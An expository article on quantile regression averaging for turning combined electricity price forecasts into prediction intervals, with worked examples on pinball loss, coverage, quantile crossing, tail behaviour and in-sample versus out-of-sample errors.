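# Quantile regression averaging: prediction intervals from combined forecasts, and their accuracy at longer horizons

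## What quantile regression averaging does

Quantile regression averaging (QRA) is a statistical method that combines several forecasts of the same quantity into a range, or a whole probability distribution, for its future value. Nowotarski and Weron (2013) introduced it for electricity prices in *Computing electricity spot price prediction intervals using quantile regression and forecast averaging*, and most of its uses since then have been in energy. QRA uses past forecasts and the outcomes that followed them to fit a separate regression equation for each probability of interest, with the forecasts as inputs. The fitted equations then give the limits of the range for the next outcome.

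Suppose a company buys electricity on a day-ahead market, where one auction sets a price for each hour of the following day. Its five models forecast tomorrow's price for the hour from 6 p.m. at 44, 46, 47, 49 and 54 euros per megawatt-hour. The mean, 48, may be enough for a budget, but to decide how high to bid and how much cash to keep in reserve, the company needs a range that will contain the price nine times in ten.

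### Basic terms

A quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated probability of falling at or below. That probability is the quantile level, written τ. If there is a 95% chance that tomorrow's price will be 65 euros or less, 65 euros is the quantile at τ = 0.95. A prediction interval runs from a lower quantile to an upper one. If the 0.05 quantile is 35 euros, the 90% interval runs from 35 to 65 euros.

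A 90% prediction interval has a nominal coverage of 90%. Empirical coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside their intervals. If 83 of the last 100 prices did, empirical coverage is 83%. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so prices should exceed a calibrated 0.95 quantile on about 5 days in 100. Calibration requires more than correct coverage. If 90 of 100 prices fall inside their intervals and the other ten all fall above, coverage is correct but both limits are too low. Sharpness is narrowness, so an interval 20 euros wide is sharper than one 30 euros wide. Narrowing an interval makes it sharper but can leave more prices outside it, so forecasters value sharpness only alongside calibration.

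The pool is the set of forecasts being combined. The company's pool has five forecasts, and Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025) used a pool of 25 in *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts*. The forecast horizon, h, is the time between making a forecast and the outcome it concerns. For day-ahead prices, the horizon is 12 to 14 hours for the first hour of the next day and 36 to 38 hours for the last, according to Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Weron (2022) in *Forecasting Electricity Prices*.

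### Pinball loss

No single outcome can show that a quantile forecast was right. If the company's 0.9 quantile is 55 and the price turns out to be 50, the forecast may have been good or far too high. Forecasters therefore use a penalty that is smallest, on average over many outcomes, when the stated value is the true quantile. The usual choice is the pinball loss, also known as the check function. For a stated value q and an outcome y it is

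τ × (y − q) if y is at or above q,

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q.

At τ = 0.9 and an outcome of 50 euros, a forecast of 45 has a penalty of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, while a forecast of 55 has a penalty of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Both miss by five euros, but the penalty for the low forecast is nine times as large. A forecaster scored this way has reason to forecast higher, but only up to a point.

To find the q that minimizes the expected loss, suppose the forecaster raises q by one cent. The loss falls by τ cents if the outcome is above q and rises by 1 − τ cents if it is below. If F(q) is the probability that the outcome falls below q, the expected decrease is τ × (1 − F(q)) cents and the expected increase is (1 − τ) × F(q) cents. The two are equal exactly when F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the τ quantile. If q is below that quantile, raising it reduces the expected loss, and if q is above, lowering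 it does.

For example, suppose the price takes each of the ten whole values from 41 to 50 equally often, and τ = 0.9. Forecasting the middle value, 45.5, gives an average loss of 1.25, and forecasting 55 gives 0.95. The average loss is lowest, at 0.45, for any forecast from 49 to 50, and nine of the ten prices lie below any value between those two. At τ = 0.5, the loss weights errors in both directions equally, so it is half the absolute error and the median is the best forecast.

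In these examples q is a fixed number. Quantile regression instead calculates q from an equation, choosing the coefficients that minimise the same loss, so q changes with the inputs. In QRA the inputs are the pool's forecasts.

### Why the models' own ranges do not suffice

Even if each of the five models came with its own 90% interval, the company could not get a reliable combined interval by simply averaging the five lower limits and the five upper limits. Weron (2015), in *Advances in probabilistic forecasting of electricity loads and prices*, explained that a weighted sum of quantiles is not, in general, the quantile of the weighted sum.

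If two models' errors each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 euros, each model's calibrated 90% interval reaches 16.4 euros either side of its forecast. Averaging the limits gives an interval of the same width around the mean forecast. If the models' errors are independent, they partly cancel in the mean, whose error has a standard deviation of only about 7.1 euros, so the averaged interval contains the price 98% of the time. If the models always make the same error, nothing cancels and the interval contains the price 90% of the time. The right width therefore depends on how the errors move together, which the separate intervals don't show. Intervals that are all too narrow may well stay too narrow after averaging. *Combining Interval Forecasts* compared simple combining rules on simulations and professionals' forecasts, and found that the rules' relative performance depended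 on the forecasters' overconfidence and the dependence among them. One way to address the problem is to combine whole distributions before reading off an interval, and Wallis (2005), in *Combining Density and Interval Forecasts*, proposed doing this with a mixture of the forecasters' distributions.

Using the range of the point forecasts as the interval, here 44 to 54, is even easier but usually worse. Each model estimates the centre of the distribution. If five models all estimated the expected price perfectly, their forecasts would be identical and the range would have zero width, but the price would still vary from day to day. Models that share data can also make the same errors, so their forecasts can agree closely and all be wrong. The pool that Lipiecki and Uniejewski used is an extreme case. Its 25 members are neural networks of one design, and their forecasts differ only through randomness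 in training, so their spread is a poor guide to how far the market may move.

Weron's slides show the effect of this mistake using results from a 2015 study of electricity demand by Liu, Nowotarski and colleagues, *Probabilistic load forecasting via Quantile Regression Averaging on sister forecasts*. One benchmark interpolated quantiles directly from eight point forecasts. The comparison used the Winkler score, which adds a penalty for each miss to the interval's width, so lower is better. For 90% intervals, the direct method scored 94.27 and QRA scored 55.85. For 50% intervals, the scores were much closer, at 26.62 and 25.04. One would expect this pattern if the eight forecasts represented the middle of the distribution fairly well but made its tails far too narrow.

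In the same results, the best single model, with a range built from its own past errors, scored 57.17 on the 90% intervals, only slightly worse than QRA. QRA's pinball loss, averaged over 99 quantile levels, was 5% lower than that model's, at 2.85 against 3.00. Most of the improvement in the 90% intervals therefore came from learning from past errors, and combining eight models added a modest amount.

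### Origins of the method

The idea of combining point forecasts dates from papers by Crane and Crotty (1967) and Bates and Granger (1969). In an influential 1984 paper, Granger and Ramanathan encouraged forecasters to find the weights by regressing outcomes on the forecasts. Koenker and Bassett introduced quantile regression separately in 1978, and economists later brought the two together. Granger, White and Kamstra (1989) estimated combining weights from past data in a way that also recalibrated the quantiles. In *Combining forecast quantiles using quantile regression*, Taylor and Bunn (1998) used quantile regression to combine several quantile estimates into one. They also warned that weights that sum to one, with no constant term, do not necessarily give an unbiased quantile, even when every input is unbiased.

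These methods needed quantile forecasts as inputs, and few electricity forecasters had any. Nowotarski and Weron instead regressed the price on the models' point forecasts, which were already plentiful, so they did not need the models' own intervals. They presented this as a natural extension of existing practice, because forecasters already combined price forecasts using regression that minimises absolute errors, which is the special case of quantile regression with τ = 0.5.

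Nowotarski and Weron's first test used 12 models and hourly prices from a New Jersey utility's area of the PJM market in the United States. Over 114 days, the 90% QRA intervals contained 92.07% of the 2,736 hourly prices. Intervals around the plain mean of the 12 forecasts, built from that mean's past errors, contained 94.44% and were wider, averaging about $26 per megawatt-hour against $21 for QRA. The best single model's intervals contained 94.23% and were slightly narrower than QRA's. Every method's intervals contained more than the intended 90%, and Nowotarski and Weron suggested that prices had been less volatile in the test period than before it. Less than four months in one market is limited evidence, but a second test gave similar results. On 26 weeks of prices from the Nordic exchange, Weron reported 89.33% coverage for QRA with a mean width of 6.78 euros. A simple autoregressive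 model, which predicts prices from their own recent values, covered 97.53% with intervals 11.14 euros wide.

### The 2014 competition

The method's reputation owes most to the Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014. The competition attracted 581 participants from 61 countries to four tracks, on electricity demand, prices, wind power and solar power (Hong, Pinson and colleagues, *Probabilistic energy forecasting*, 2016). Weron counted 287 contestants in the price track. Each had to submit 99 quantiles for every hour of the next day, and the organisers scored them by pinball loss. The organisers' *Winners Announced for Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014* (2015) lists Pierre Gaillard, Yannig Goude and Raphaël Nédellec of the French utility EDF first and Katarzyna Maciejowska and Jakub Nowotarski of Wrocław second.

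Maciejowska and colleagues describe both entries as variants of QRA. This is a good description of the second-placed entry, *A hybrid model for GEFCom2014 probabilistic electricity price forecasting* (Maciejowska and Nowotarski, 2016), which extended QRA into four steps: point forecasting, pre-filtering, quantile regression and post-processing. The winning entry, *Probabilistic load and price forecasting* (Gaillard, Goude and Nédellec, 2015), fits the description more loosely because it relied mainly on an additive model, a regression in which each input has its own smooth curve. The team used one such model to estimate the expected value and another to estimate the variance, then ran a quantile regression on the two results. For prices they also combined a pool of competing models, with weights that they updated as outcomes arrived. The competition is therefore good evidence for quantile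 regression on the output of other models, but weaker evidence for plain QRA.

Nowotarski and Weron's working paper on QRA is dated 31 December 2013, so the method was in print months before the competition opened, although Maciejowska and colleagues also write that it was "originally developed" for the Polish team's entry. O'Connor, Bahloul and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Evolution of Probabilistic Price Forecasting Techniques* that QRA became popular after the competition. The scale of its use has also grown. Lipiecki and Uniejewski fit 99 quantile levels for each of 24 hours and refit them daily, for a total of 2,376 equations a day.

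### Three meanings of "worse at longer horizons"

Almost all of this experience is with next-day forecasts. Maciejowska and colleagues note that research on electricity prices has generally covered horizons of up to 48 hours. A company that wants a range for next week or next month needs to know whether the method gets worse as the horizon h grows, and "worse" can mean three different things.

Lower accuracy at longer horizons can mean a larger pinball loss. Some increase is unavoidable because the distant future is usually harder to predict. Suppose prices are normally distributed around their expected value, with a standard deviation of 10 euros one day ahead and 20 euros one week ahead. Even a forecaster who knew both distributions exactly would have an average pinball loss, at τ = 0.9, of about 1.8 one day ahead and 3.5 one week ahead.

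Lower accuracy at longer horizons can mean poorer coverage. A nominal 90% interval might contain 90 outcomes in 100 one day ahead but only 78 in 100 one week ahead. A calibrated interval would widen as uncertainty grows, keeping its coverage near 90%.

It can also mean a smaller advantage over equal weighting, which takes a plain mean or median of the pool without estimating weights. Suppose QRA has an average loss of 1.8 one day ahead and 3.96 one week ahead, while an interval built around the plain mean has losses of 2.0 and 4.0. QRA's advantage shrinks from 10% to 1%, even though its coverage may stay at 90% throughout. Conversely, a sudden change in the market can worsen the coverage of both methods without reducing QRA's advantage over the plain mean.

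## Fitting one equation for each quantile

QRA uses the same equation at every horizon. If the pool contains M forecasts, f1 to fM, the forecast of the quantile at level τ is

Q(τ) = β0(τ) + β1(τ) × f1 + β2(τ) × f2 + … + βM(τ) × fM.

The intercept β0(τ) adds the same number of euros every day, and the other coefficients are the weights on the forecasts. Every quantile level has its own intercept and weights, so the company with five models needs six coefficients for each quantile. *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* (Lipiecki, Uniejewski and Weron, 2024) fits the equation once at τ = 0.05 and once at τ = 0.95 to get a 90% interval. It also fits each hour of the day separately, so the equation for 6 p.m. uses only past 6 p.m. prices.

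### Finding the coefficients

QRA estimates the coefficients from a training window, a run of past days with both the forecasts and the prices that followed. Lipiecki and Uniejewski used the latest 364 days and moved the window forward daily. Any set of coefficients gives a predicted quantile for each day in the window, and comparing that quantile with the day's price gives a pinball loss. QRA chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of these losses.

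Koenker and Hallock (2001), in *Quantile Regression*, describe this as minimising an asymmetrically weighted sum of absolute errors. At τ = 0.5 it becomes least absolute deviation (LAD) averaging, the absolute-error regression that QRA extends. Nowotarski and Weron favoured absolute errors because electricity prices have spikes. Squaring the errors makes a miss of 100 euros count a hundred times as much as a miss of 10, instead of ten times, so a model that is usually good can lose most of its weight after a few bad days.

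Least-squares regression has a formula for its coefficients. Quantile regression has none, because the slope of the pinball loss changes abruptly where the price equals the stated quantile. It can, however, take the form of a linear program, a problem in which both the quantity to minimise and the constraints are linear. For each day t in the window, let u_t be the amount by which the price y_t exceeds the fitted quantile, and v_t the amount by which it falls short. The program is then

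minimise the sum over all days of τ × u_t + (1 − τ) × v_t,

subject to y_t = β0 + β1 × f1,t + … + βM × fM,t + u_t − v_t, with u_t ≥ 0 and v_t ≥ 0.

On each day, the best solution has at most one of u_t and v_t above zero. If both were positive, lowering each by a cent would leave the equation true and reduce the sum by τ + (1 − τ) = 1 cent. The sum therefore equals the total pinball loss.

Many solvers accept only unknowns that cannot be negative, so Lipiecki and Uniejewski write each coefficient as a positive part minus a negative part. With M forecasts and T days, the problem has 2(M + T + 1) unknowns and T equations. Their 25 forecasts and 364-day window give 780 unknowns and 364 equations, which is small by modern standards. One processor thread on an Apple M2 Pro chip took about 30 seconds to run the 2,376 fits for a full day's forecasts, or roughly a hundredth of a second each.

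The calculation was much harder before computers. According to *Quantile regression 40 years on* (Koenker, 2017), Francis Edgeworth proposed median regression in the 1880s, with an algorithm that anticipated modern methods for linear programs. The idea received little attention until the 1950s, when economists recognised the problem as a linear program.

If a linear program has a solution, it has one at a corner of the region its constraints allow. In quantile regression, a corner is a set of coefficients for which the fitted quantile equals the actual price on as many days as there are coefficients. With six coefficients, the fitted quantile usually equals the price on exactly six days of the window.

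### One forecast, by hand

The simplest useful case has one forecast with its weight fixed at 1, so only the intercept has to be estimated. The quantile is then the forecast plus this constant. Suppose the company has nine past errors (price minus forecast), which from smallest to largest are −8, −5, −3, −1, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 15 euros.

At τ = 0.2, each euro by which an error lies above the shift adds 0.2 to the loss, and each euro by which it lies below adds 0.8. The total loss is 16.4 for a shift of −8, 14.0 for −5 and 14.4 for −3. The best shift is −5. Raising it by one euro would reduce the loss by 0.2 on each of the seven larger errors, or 1.4 in all, but increase it by 0.8 on each of the other two, or 1.6. Lowering it by one euro would reduce the loss by 0.8 on the error of −8 but increase it by 0.2 on each of the other eight, or 1.6.

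At τ = 0.8, the weights are reversed. The total loss is 18.2 for a shift of 4, 17.8 for a shift of 6 and 25.0 for a shift of 15, so the best shift is 6. If tomorrow's forecast is 60 euros, the 60% interval runs from the 0.2 quantile, 55 euros, to the 0.8 quantile, 66 euros.

The interval extends further above the forecast than below it because the past errors did. It depends more on how the errors rank than on their size. If the largest error had been 150 euros instead of 15, the best shift at τ = 0.8 would still be 6. This resistance to spikes is useful for an interval that covers the middle 60% of outcomes, but it means the interval doesn't show how large the errors can be on the worst days.

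With the weight fixed at 1, QRA is the same as adding quantiles of past errors to a forecast. Lipiecki and Uniejewski include this method among their benchmarks and call it historical simulation, its name in finance. Its intervals move up and down with the forecast, but their width is always the same.

### What the intercept does

In this example the intercept alone corrects the forecast's bias and separates the lower limit from the upper one. Without an intercept, each limit could only be a multiple of the forecast. Suppose the lower limit were 0.9 times the forecast and the upper limit 1.1 times. A forecast of 50 euros would give a reasonable interval of 45 to 55. A forecast of zero would give an interval of zero width, and a forecast of −20 would put the lower limit, −18, above the upper limit, −22.

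Such forecasts do occur, since Germany allows negative electricity prices. Lipiecki and colleagues note that the German day-ahead price fell to −500 euros, the lowest the market permitted, on 2 July 2023. The loss function in Nowotarski and Weron's working paper has no separate intercept, but later descriptions of QRA, such as *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach* (2023), include one.

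### Two forecasts and a changing width

A second forecast lets the width change from day to day. Suppose model A ignores power-station outages and model B allows for them. On ordinary days the two forecasts agree. When a large station is out of service, B's forecast is 10 euros above A's, and prices are both higher and harder to predict. The company has records for nine days of each kind:

| Kind of day | Price minus forecast A, in euros |
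|---|---|
| B equals A | −8, −5, −3, −1, 0, 2, 4, 6, 15 |
| B is 10 above A | −9, −3, 0, 3, 5, 8, 11, 14, 27 |

To keep the calculation short, let the two weights sum to 1, although ordinary QRA does not require this. If w is the weight on B, the quantile is A + β0 + w × (B − A). This is A + β0 on ordinary days and A + β0 + 10w on outage days. Because β0 and w let the amount added to A be set independently for each type of day, the fit separates into two problems of the kind already solved. Koenker describes the same simplification for comparing a treated group with an untreated one, where the solution is the ordinary quantile of each group.

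At τ = 0.2, the best shifts are the second-lowest errors, −5 on ordinary days and −3 on outage days. This gives β0 = −5 and w = 0.2. At τ = 0.8, the best shifts are the second-highest errors, 6 and 14, which give β0 = 6 and w = 0.8. The two equations are

Q(0.2) = −5 + 0.8 × A + 0.2 × B,

Q(0.8) = 6 + 0.2 × A + 0.8 × B.

Subtracting the lower bound from the upper gives a width of 11 + 0.6 × (B − A). The interval is 11 euros wide when the forecasts agree, and each euro by which B exceeds A adds 60 cents. If both quantiles had the same weights, the forecasts would cancel and the width would always equal the difference between the intercepts. QRA can therefore widen an interval on uncertain days only if the weights differ between quantiles.

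| A | B | 0.2 quantile | 0.8 quantile | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 55 | 66 | 11 |
| 60 | 65 | 56 | 70 | 14 |
| 60 | 70 | 57 | 74 | 17 |
| 60 | 50 | 53 | 58 | 5 |
| 60 | 40 | 51 | 50 | −1 |

The last two rows show how the equations can fail outside the range of the training data. B was never below A in the training window, so the company has no evidence about such days, and the equations extend the same straight lines in the other direction. When B is 10 euros below A, the forecasts differ as much as on an outage day, yet the interval is less than half as wide as on an ordinary day. When B is 20 euros below A, the lower limit is above the upper one.

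QRA also relied on different forecasts for different quantiles in Lipiecki and Uniejewski's real data. They sorted their 25 neural network forecasts each day from lowest to highest, so each weight belonged to a rank rather than a particular network. They counted how often two versions of QRA that restrain the weights gave each rank a nonzero weight. Both versions chose the extreme forecasts far more often than the middle ones, with the lowest forecast appearing more often in the equations for low quantiles and the highest in those for high quantiles. Such equations should give wider intervals when the networks disagree. Sorting also avoids the problem in the table, since the highest forecast cannot be below the lowest.

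Another argument for letting the weights vary applies when the models supply whole distributions instead of single numbers. Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* that averaging quantiles with the same weights at every level preserves any shape the models share. If every model supplies a bell curve, the combination is a bell curve too, even if actual prices have much heavier tails. Weights that differ between levels can correct the shape, but the company's five weights then become 495 for 99 levels, and all of them must be estimated from the same past prices.

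### Coverage inside the training window

An equation with an intercept has almost exactly the right coverage on the days used to fit it, because at the best intercept, raising or lowering all the fitted quantiles together cannot reduce the total loss.

Suppose the window has n days. On N of them the price is strictly below the fitted quantile, and on Z of them it equals the fitted quantile. Raising the intercept by one cent saves τ cents on each of the n − N − Z days with higher prices and costs 1 − τ cents on each of the other N + Z days. The cost must be at least as large as the saving, which simplifies to N + Z ≥ τ × n. Lowering the intercept by one cent saves 1 − τ cents on N days and costs τ cents on the rest, which gives N ≤ τ × n. Together,

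N/n ≤ τ ≤ (N + Z)/n.

Koenker states the result with the number of coefficients in place of Z because, except in special cases, the fitted quantile cannot equal the price on more days than there are coefficients. In the example with nine errors and τ = 0.2, one error was below the shift and one equaled it, and 0.2 lies between 1/9 and 2/9, as the result requires.

For the company, with six coefficients, 364 days and τ = 0.95, between 340 and 345 prices (93.4% to 94.8%) must be strictly below the fitted quantile. With 25 forecasts, the number could be as low as 320. In either case, at most 5% of the prices can be above the fitted 0.95 quantile and at most 5% below the fitted 0.05 quantile. A 90% interval must therefore contain at least 90% of the prices in its training window, if prices equal to a limit count as inside.

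### Coverage on new days

This result holds for any forecasts, because the derivation assumed nothing about them. If the company replaced its five forecasts with five columns of random numbers, the fitted intervals would be wider but would still contain at least 90% of the prices in the window. The result also applies only to the window as a whole, so coverage can be correct overall even if every miss falls in winter. It is not evidence that the models are useful, that the equation has the right form or that next month will resemble last year.

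Even if the equation has the right form and the market doesn't change, coverage usually falls on new days. The fit adapts to the accidents of the training window as well as to its real patterns, so it flatters itself on those days. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, calculated the size of this effect in a favourable case. They assumed that outcomes truly follow a linear equation, that the inputs are normally distributed and that the observations are independent. With d inputs and n observations, the fitted quantile at a level τ above 0.5 has a coverage on new data of roughly

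τ − (τ − 0.5) × d/n,

provided that both numbers are large and d/n is small. At τ = 0.9 with ten observations per input, the fitted quantile is above only about 86% of new outcomes.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, found the same pattern in simulations with 300 observations and τ = 0.9, where about 10% of new outcomes should exceed the fitted quantile. The share was close to 10% with one input, visibly higher with 15 or 30, and more than 20% with 90. The formula from Bai and colleagues gives 22% for 90 inputs, although 90 inputs for 300 observations is not a small ratio.

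For 25 forecasts and 364 days, the formula gives a coverage of about 92% for a 0.95 quantile. If the lower limit is off by as much, a 90% interval would contain about 84% of new prices. This estimate is rough, because electricity prices on neighbouring days are not independent, but it agrees with published results. *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* (2023) describes QRA's intervals for electricity prices as tending to be too narrow, and Lipiecki and Uniejewski found larger coverage errors for plain QRA than for versions with fewer inputs or restrained weights.

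Changes in the market can outweigh this effect. A calmer market probably explains why QRA's intervals contained slightly too many prices in Nowotarski and Weron's first test.

### From separate quantiles to a distribution

A company that wants more than one interval can fit an equation at each of many levels. The usual choice is the 99 percentiles, from τ = 0.01 to τ = 0.99, which approximate the whole distribution of tomorrow's price. Fitting many levels is also a sensible way to improve the scores used to judge forecast distributions. The weighted interval score (WIS) is, up to a constant, the average pinball loss over a set of levels placed symmetrically around 0.5. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is twice the pinball loss integrated over all levels. Fakoor and colleagues observe that minimising the pinball loss at many levels thus minimises the WIS on the training data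 and approximately minimises the CRPS.

Each quantile is fitted separately, so the 99 results can be out of order. Quantile crossing occurs when a higher quantile comes out below a lower one, as in the last row of the table of intervals above. No distribution can have crossed quantiles. If the 0.2 quantile were 51 and the 0.8 quantile were 50, the price would have an 80% chance of being 50 or less but only a 20% chance of being 51 or less.

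Fitted quantiles can cross even when the fits are perfectly accurate. The equations for two levels are straight lines, or flat surfaces when there are several forecasts, so they must meet somewhere if their slopes differ. In the example with models A and B, they meet when B is about 18.3 euros below A. Neighbouring percentiles are much closer together than the 0.2 and 0.8 quantiles, so much smaller differences in their weights can make them cross. *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction* (2025) attributes crossing to the numerical inefficiency of quantile regression, and numerical error may also contribute.

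Crossing cannot happen everywhere, however. According to the documentation of EViews, a statistics program, Bassett and Koenker noted that fitted quantiles are always in order when every input is at its average. The reason lies in a simple property of the pinball loss. For a stated value q and an outcome y, raising the level from τ1 to τ2 changes the loss by exactly

(τ2 − τ1) × (y − q),

whether y is above or below q. A larger q makes this change smaller, so between two stated values it is always better to give the larger one to the higher level.

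If the equation fitted at τ1 gave higher values, on average over the training window, than the equation fitted at τ2, exchanging the two would reduce their combined loss. This is impossible, because each equation already has the smallest possible loss at its own level. The average fitted value must therefore be at least as high at τ2 as at τ1, and with linear equations this average is the fitted value at the average inputs. In the example, B exceeds A by 5 euros on average, and at that difference the interval is 14 euros wide. Crossing is therefore a problem on unusual days, when some forecasts are far from their averages or from their usual relation to one another.

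### Repairing crossed quantiles

Forecasters can prevent crossing during the fit or repair it afterwards. To prevent it, they fit all the levels together and require the quantiles to be in order at a chosen set of inputs. Fakoor and colleagues note that these constraints may improve accuracy, because they limit how freely the coefficients can vary. But a joint fit takes more computation and guarantees the order only at the chosen inputs. A QRA user can at least include tomorrow's forecasts in that set, since they are available before the fit.

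Repairing the quantiles after fitting takes much less computation and works for any inputs. Sorting puts the fitted values in ascending order and assigns them to the levels in that order. Suppose the quantiles at levels 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 are 70, 73, 71 and 74 euros. Sorting turns them into 70, 71, 73 and 74. Isotonic repair averages neighbours that are out of order to find the ordered list with the smallest sum of squared changes from the original. Here it gives 70, 72, 72 and 74. Lipiecki and Uniejewski sort the quantiles separately for each day and hour, as does *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction*.

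Fakoor and colleagues proved that neither repair can increase the sum of the pinball losses, whatever the outcome turns out to be. With levels placed symmetrically around 0.5, neither can worsen the WIS. For sorting, the reason is the property that keeps fitted quantiles in order at the average inputs. If a lower level τ1 has the larger of two values and a higher level τ2 has the smaller, swapping them reduces the combined loss by

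(τ2 − τ1) × (the difference between the two values).

The outcome does not appear in this expression, so the reduction is the same whatever happens. Repeatedly swapping crossed neighbours sorts any list, and each swap reduces the loss. Sorting therefore strictly improves the WIS whenever it changes the order.

Isotonic repair replaces two crossed values with their average. Because the pinball loss is convex, if both values are scored at the lower level, the total loss is no greater with two copies of the average than with the original values. Scoring the second value at the higher level instead favors the average further, because the repair raises the value at that level. Fakoor and colleagues extend the argument to longer runs of values, which the usual algorithm for isotonic repair averages one group at a time. They also restate older results by other statisticians showing that neither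 repair can move the list as a whole further from the true quantiles.

Putting crossed quantiles back in order often reduces the loss only slightly. Swapping 73 and 71 at levels 0.91 and 0.92 lowers the total loss across 99 levels by 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 euros. For neighbouring percentiles, the main benefit of reordering is that the quantiles then describe a possible distribution.

The guarantee also applies only to the summed loss, not to the loss at each level. Suppose the price turns out to be 55 euros, and the forecasts are the crossed pair from the table, 51 euros at τ = 0.2 and 50 at τ = 0.8. Sorting reduces the combined loss from 4.8 to 4.2 but raises the loss at τ = 0.2 from 0.8 to 1.0, so a company that used only that quantile would have done slightly better without sorting.

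More importantly, sorting cannot recover information missing from the fit. In the same example, the sorted 60% interval runs from 50 to 51 euros on a day when the two models' forecasts differ by 20 euros. Sorting puts the quantiles in order and improves the WIS, but the interval is still absurdly narrow. A large crossing is a sign that tomorrow's forecasts are unlike those in the training window. The frequency and size of crossings are therefore worth recording before sorting removes them.

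### Between and beyond the fitted levels

A set of 99 ordered quantiles gives only points on a distribution. To find the probability of a price at or below a value between two quantiles, forecasters can join neighbouring points with straight lines. If the 0.94 quantile is 68 euros and the 0.95 quantile is 70, this gives a 94.5% chance that the price will be 69 or less. With percentiles so close together, the method of joining them usually matters little. Isotonic repair can give neighbouring levels the same value. If the 0.91 and 0.92 quantiles of another forecast are both 72 euros, that forecast has a 1% chance of a price of exactly 72, which is harmless for most purposes.

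Interpolation stops at the outermost quantiles. The price has a 1% chance of falling below the 0.01 quantile and a 1% chance of exceeding the 0.99 quantile, but QRA does not estimate how far beyond them it might go. The same difficulty appears in the example with nine past errors, where the best shift at every level above 8/9 is the largest error, 15 euros. The 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 quantiles are identical because nine errors are too few to distinguish a 1-in-10 event from a 1-in-100 event.

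A window of 364 days is better, but at most three of its prices can be above the fitted 0.99 quantile. That quantile therefore depends on a few unusual days, and with 25 forecasts the fit has 26 coefficients to adjust to them. Lipiecki and Uniejewski, who scored each interval by the average pinball loss of its two limits, found results consistent with this weakness. Plain QRA had a lower loss than historical simulation for 80% intervals (4.227 against 4.425) and 90% intervals (2.760 against 2.925), but a higher one for 98% intervals (1.088 against 1.002), whose limits are the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles.

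Anyone who needs a complete distribution must therefore add an assumption about the tails. The simplest is to treat the outermost quantiles as the lowest and highest possible prices, which certainly makes the range too narrow. Another is to attach a curve with a chosen rate of decline, and a market's legal price limits can provide a final bound. The choice hardly affects a 90% interval, but it can largely determine an average cost. Suppose two distributions share the same 99 fitted quantiles, and the 0.99 quantile is 100 euros. Prices above it contribute 1.10 euros to the expected price if they average 110 euros, and 6.00 euros if they average 600.

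## Choosing the forecasts and the past record to learn from

QRA estimates its coefficients entirely from the forecasts and prices in the training window, so they are only as good as those data. An equation fitted to misleading data will still have the right coverage inside the window, and its faults will show only on new days.

### Forecasts made before the outcome

Suppose the company wants model A's forecast for 6 p.m. on 3 March last year. It can fit the model on prices up to 2 March and forecast the next day, which gives an out-of-sample error. Or it can fit the model once on the whole year and take the fitted value for 3 March, which gives an in-sample error. The second way is much quicker, but its errors are usually too small, because the price on 3 March helped determine the model's coefficients.

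In least-squares regression with p coefficients, n observations and noise of variance σ², the mean squared error is on average σ² × (1 − p/n) on the fitted data and σ² × (1 + p/n) on new outcomes with the same inputs. With 20 coefficients and 100 days of data, the error is 0.8σ² on the fitted data and 1.2σ² on the new outcomes. If the errors are normally distributed, a 90% interval built from the in-sample errors contains only about 82% of new prices.

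In-sample errors can also distort the weights. If a model is flexible enough to reproduce its training prices almost exactly, the regression gives it nearly all the weight, however badly it forecasts.

To build an out-of-sample record, the company fits the model for each past day on earlier data only and stores the forecast. This splits the history into one part for fitting the model and another for the record of forecasts, so lengthening one shortens the other. *From electricity prices to profits* (2026) reserves the latest 182 observations for the quantile regression and fits the price model on the data before them. *Combining Probabilistic Load Forecasts* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) divides its data into four parts, for fitting the models, tuning their settings, fitting the combining weights and testing the result.

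Information can also leak into the record less obviously, through the choice of a model's design. In *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) allowed each model only the data available at 9:20 a.m. on the day before delivery, when bidding closed. But they point out that the record they used to set the weights begins in the months they had used to choose one model's design. That model's early forecasts may therefore look slightly better than its later ones, although the leak doesn't affect the 2025 prices on which they tested the combination.

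In-sample errors can sometimes do better than out-of-sample errors. *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on 14,407 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, each 324 months long, forecasting the last 12 months of each at horizons of 1 to 12 months. It uses three standard models: Theta, which adds part of a straight-line trend to a smoothed average; exponential smoothing (ETS), which gives recent months the most weight; and ARIMA, which predicts a series from its own past values and errors. Four methods then turn each forecast into a distribution, once from in-sample errors and once from out-of-sample errors. One of the four, quantile regression on a single forecast, is QRA with a pool of one forecast. The table shows each version's percentage improvement in CRPS over the bell curve that the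 model's software supplies.

| Method | Theta, in | Theta, out | ETS, in | ETS, out | ARIMA, in | ARIMA, out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 3.10 | 2.58 | 3.25 | 1.76 | 3.52 | 3.15 |
| Conformal prediction (symmetric intervals from absolute errors) | 2.56 | 2.33 | 3.14 | 1.79 | 3.67 | 3.37 |
| Quantile regression | 4.59 | 3.48 | 0.52 | 2.30 | 4.53 | 3.91 |
| GARCH (error variance that changes over time) | 2.08 | 1.15 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 2.67 | 1.78 |

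In-sample errors gave the larger improvement in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was quantile regression on the ETS forecasts.

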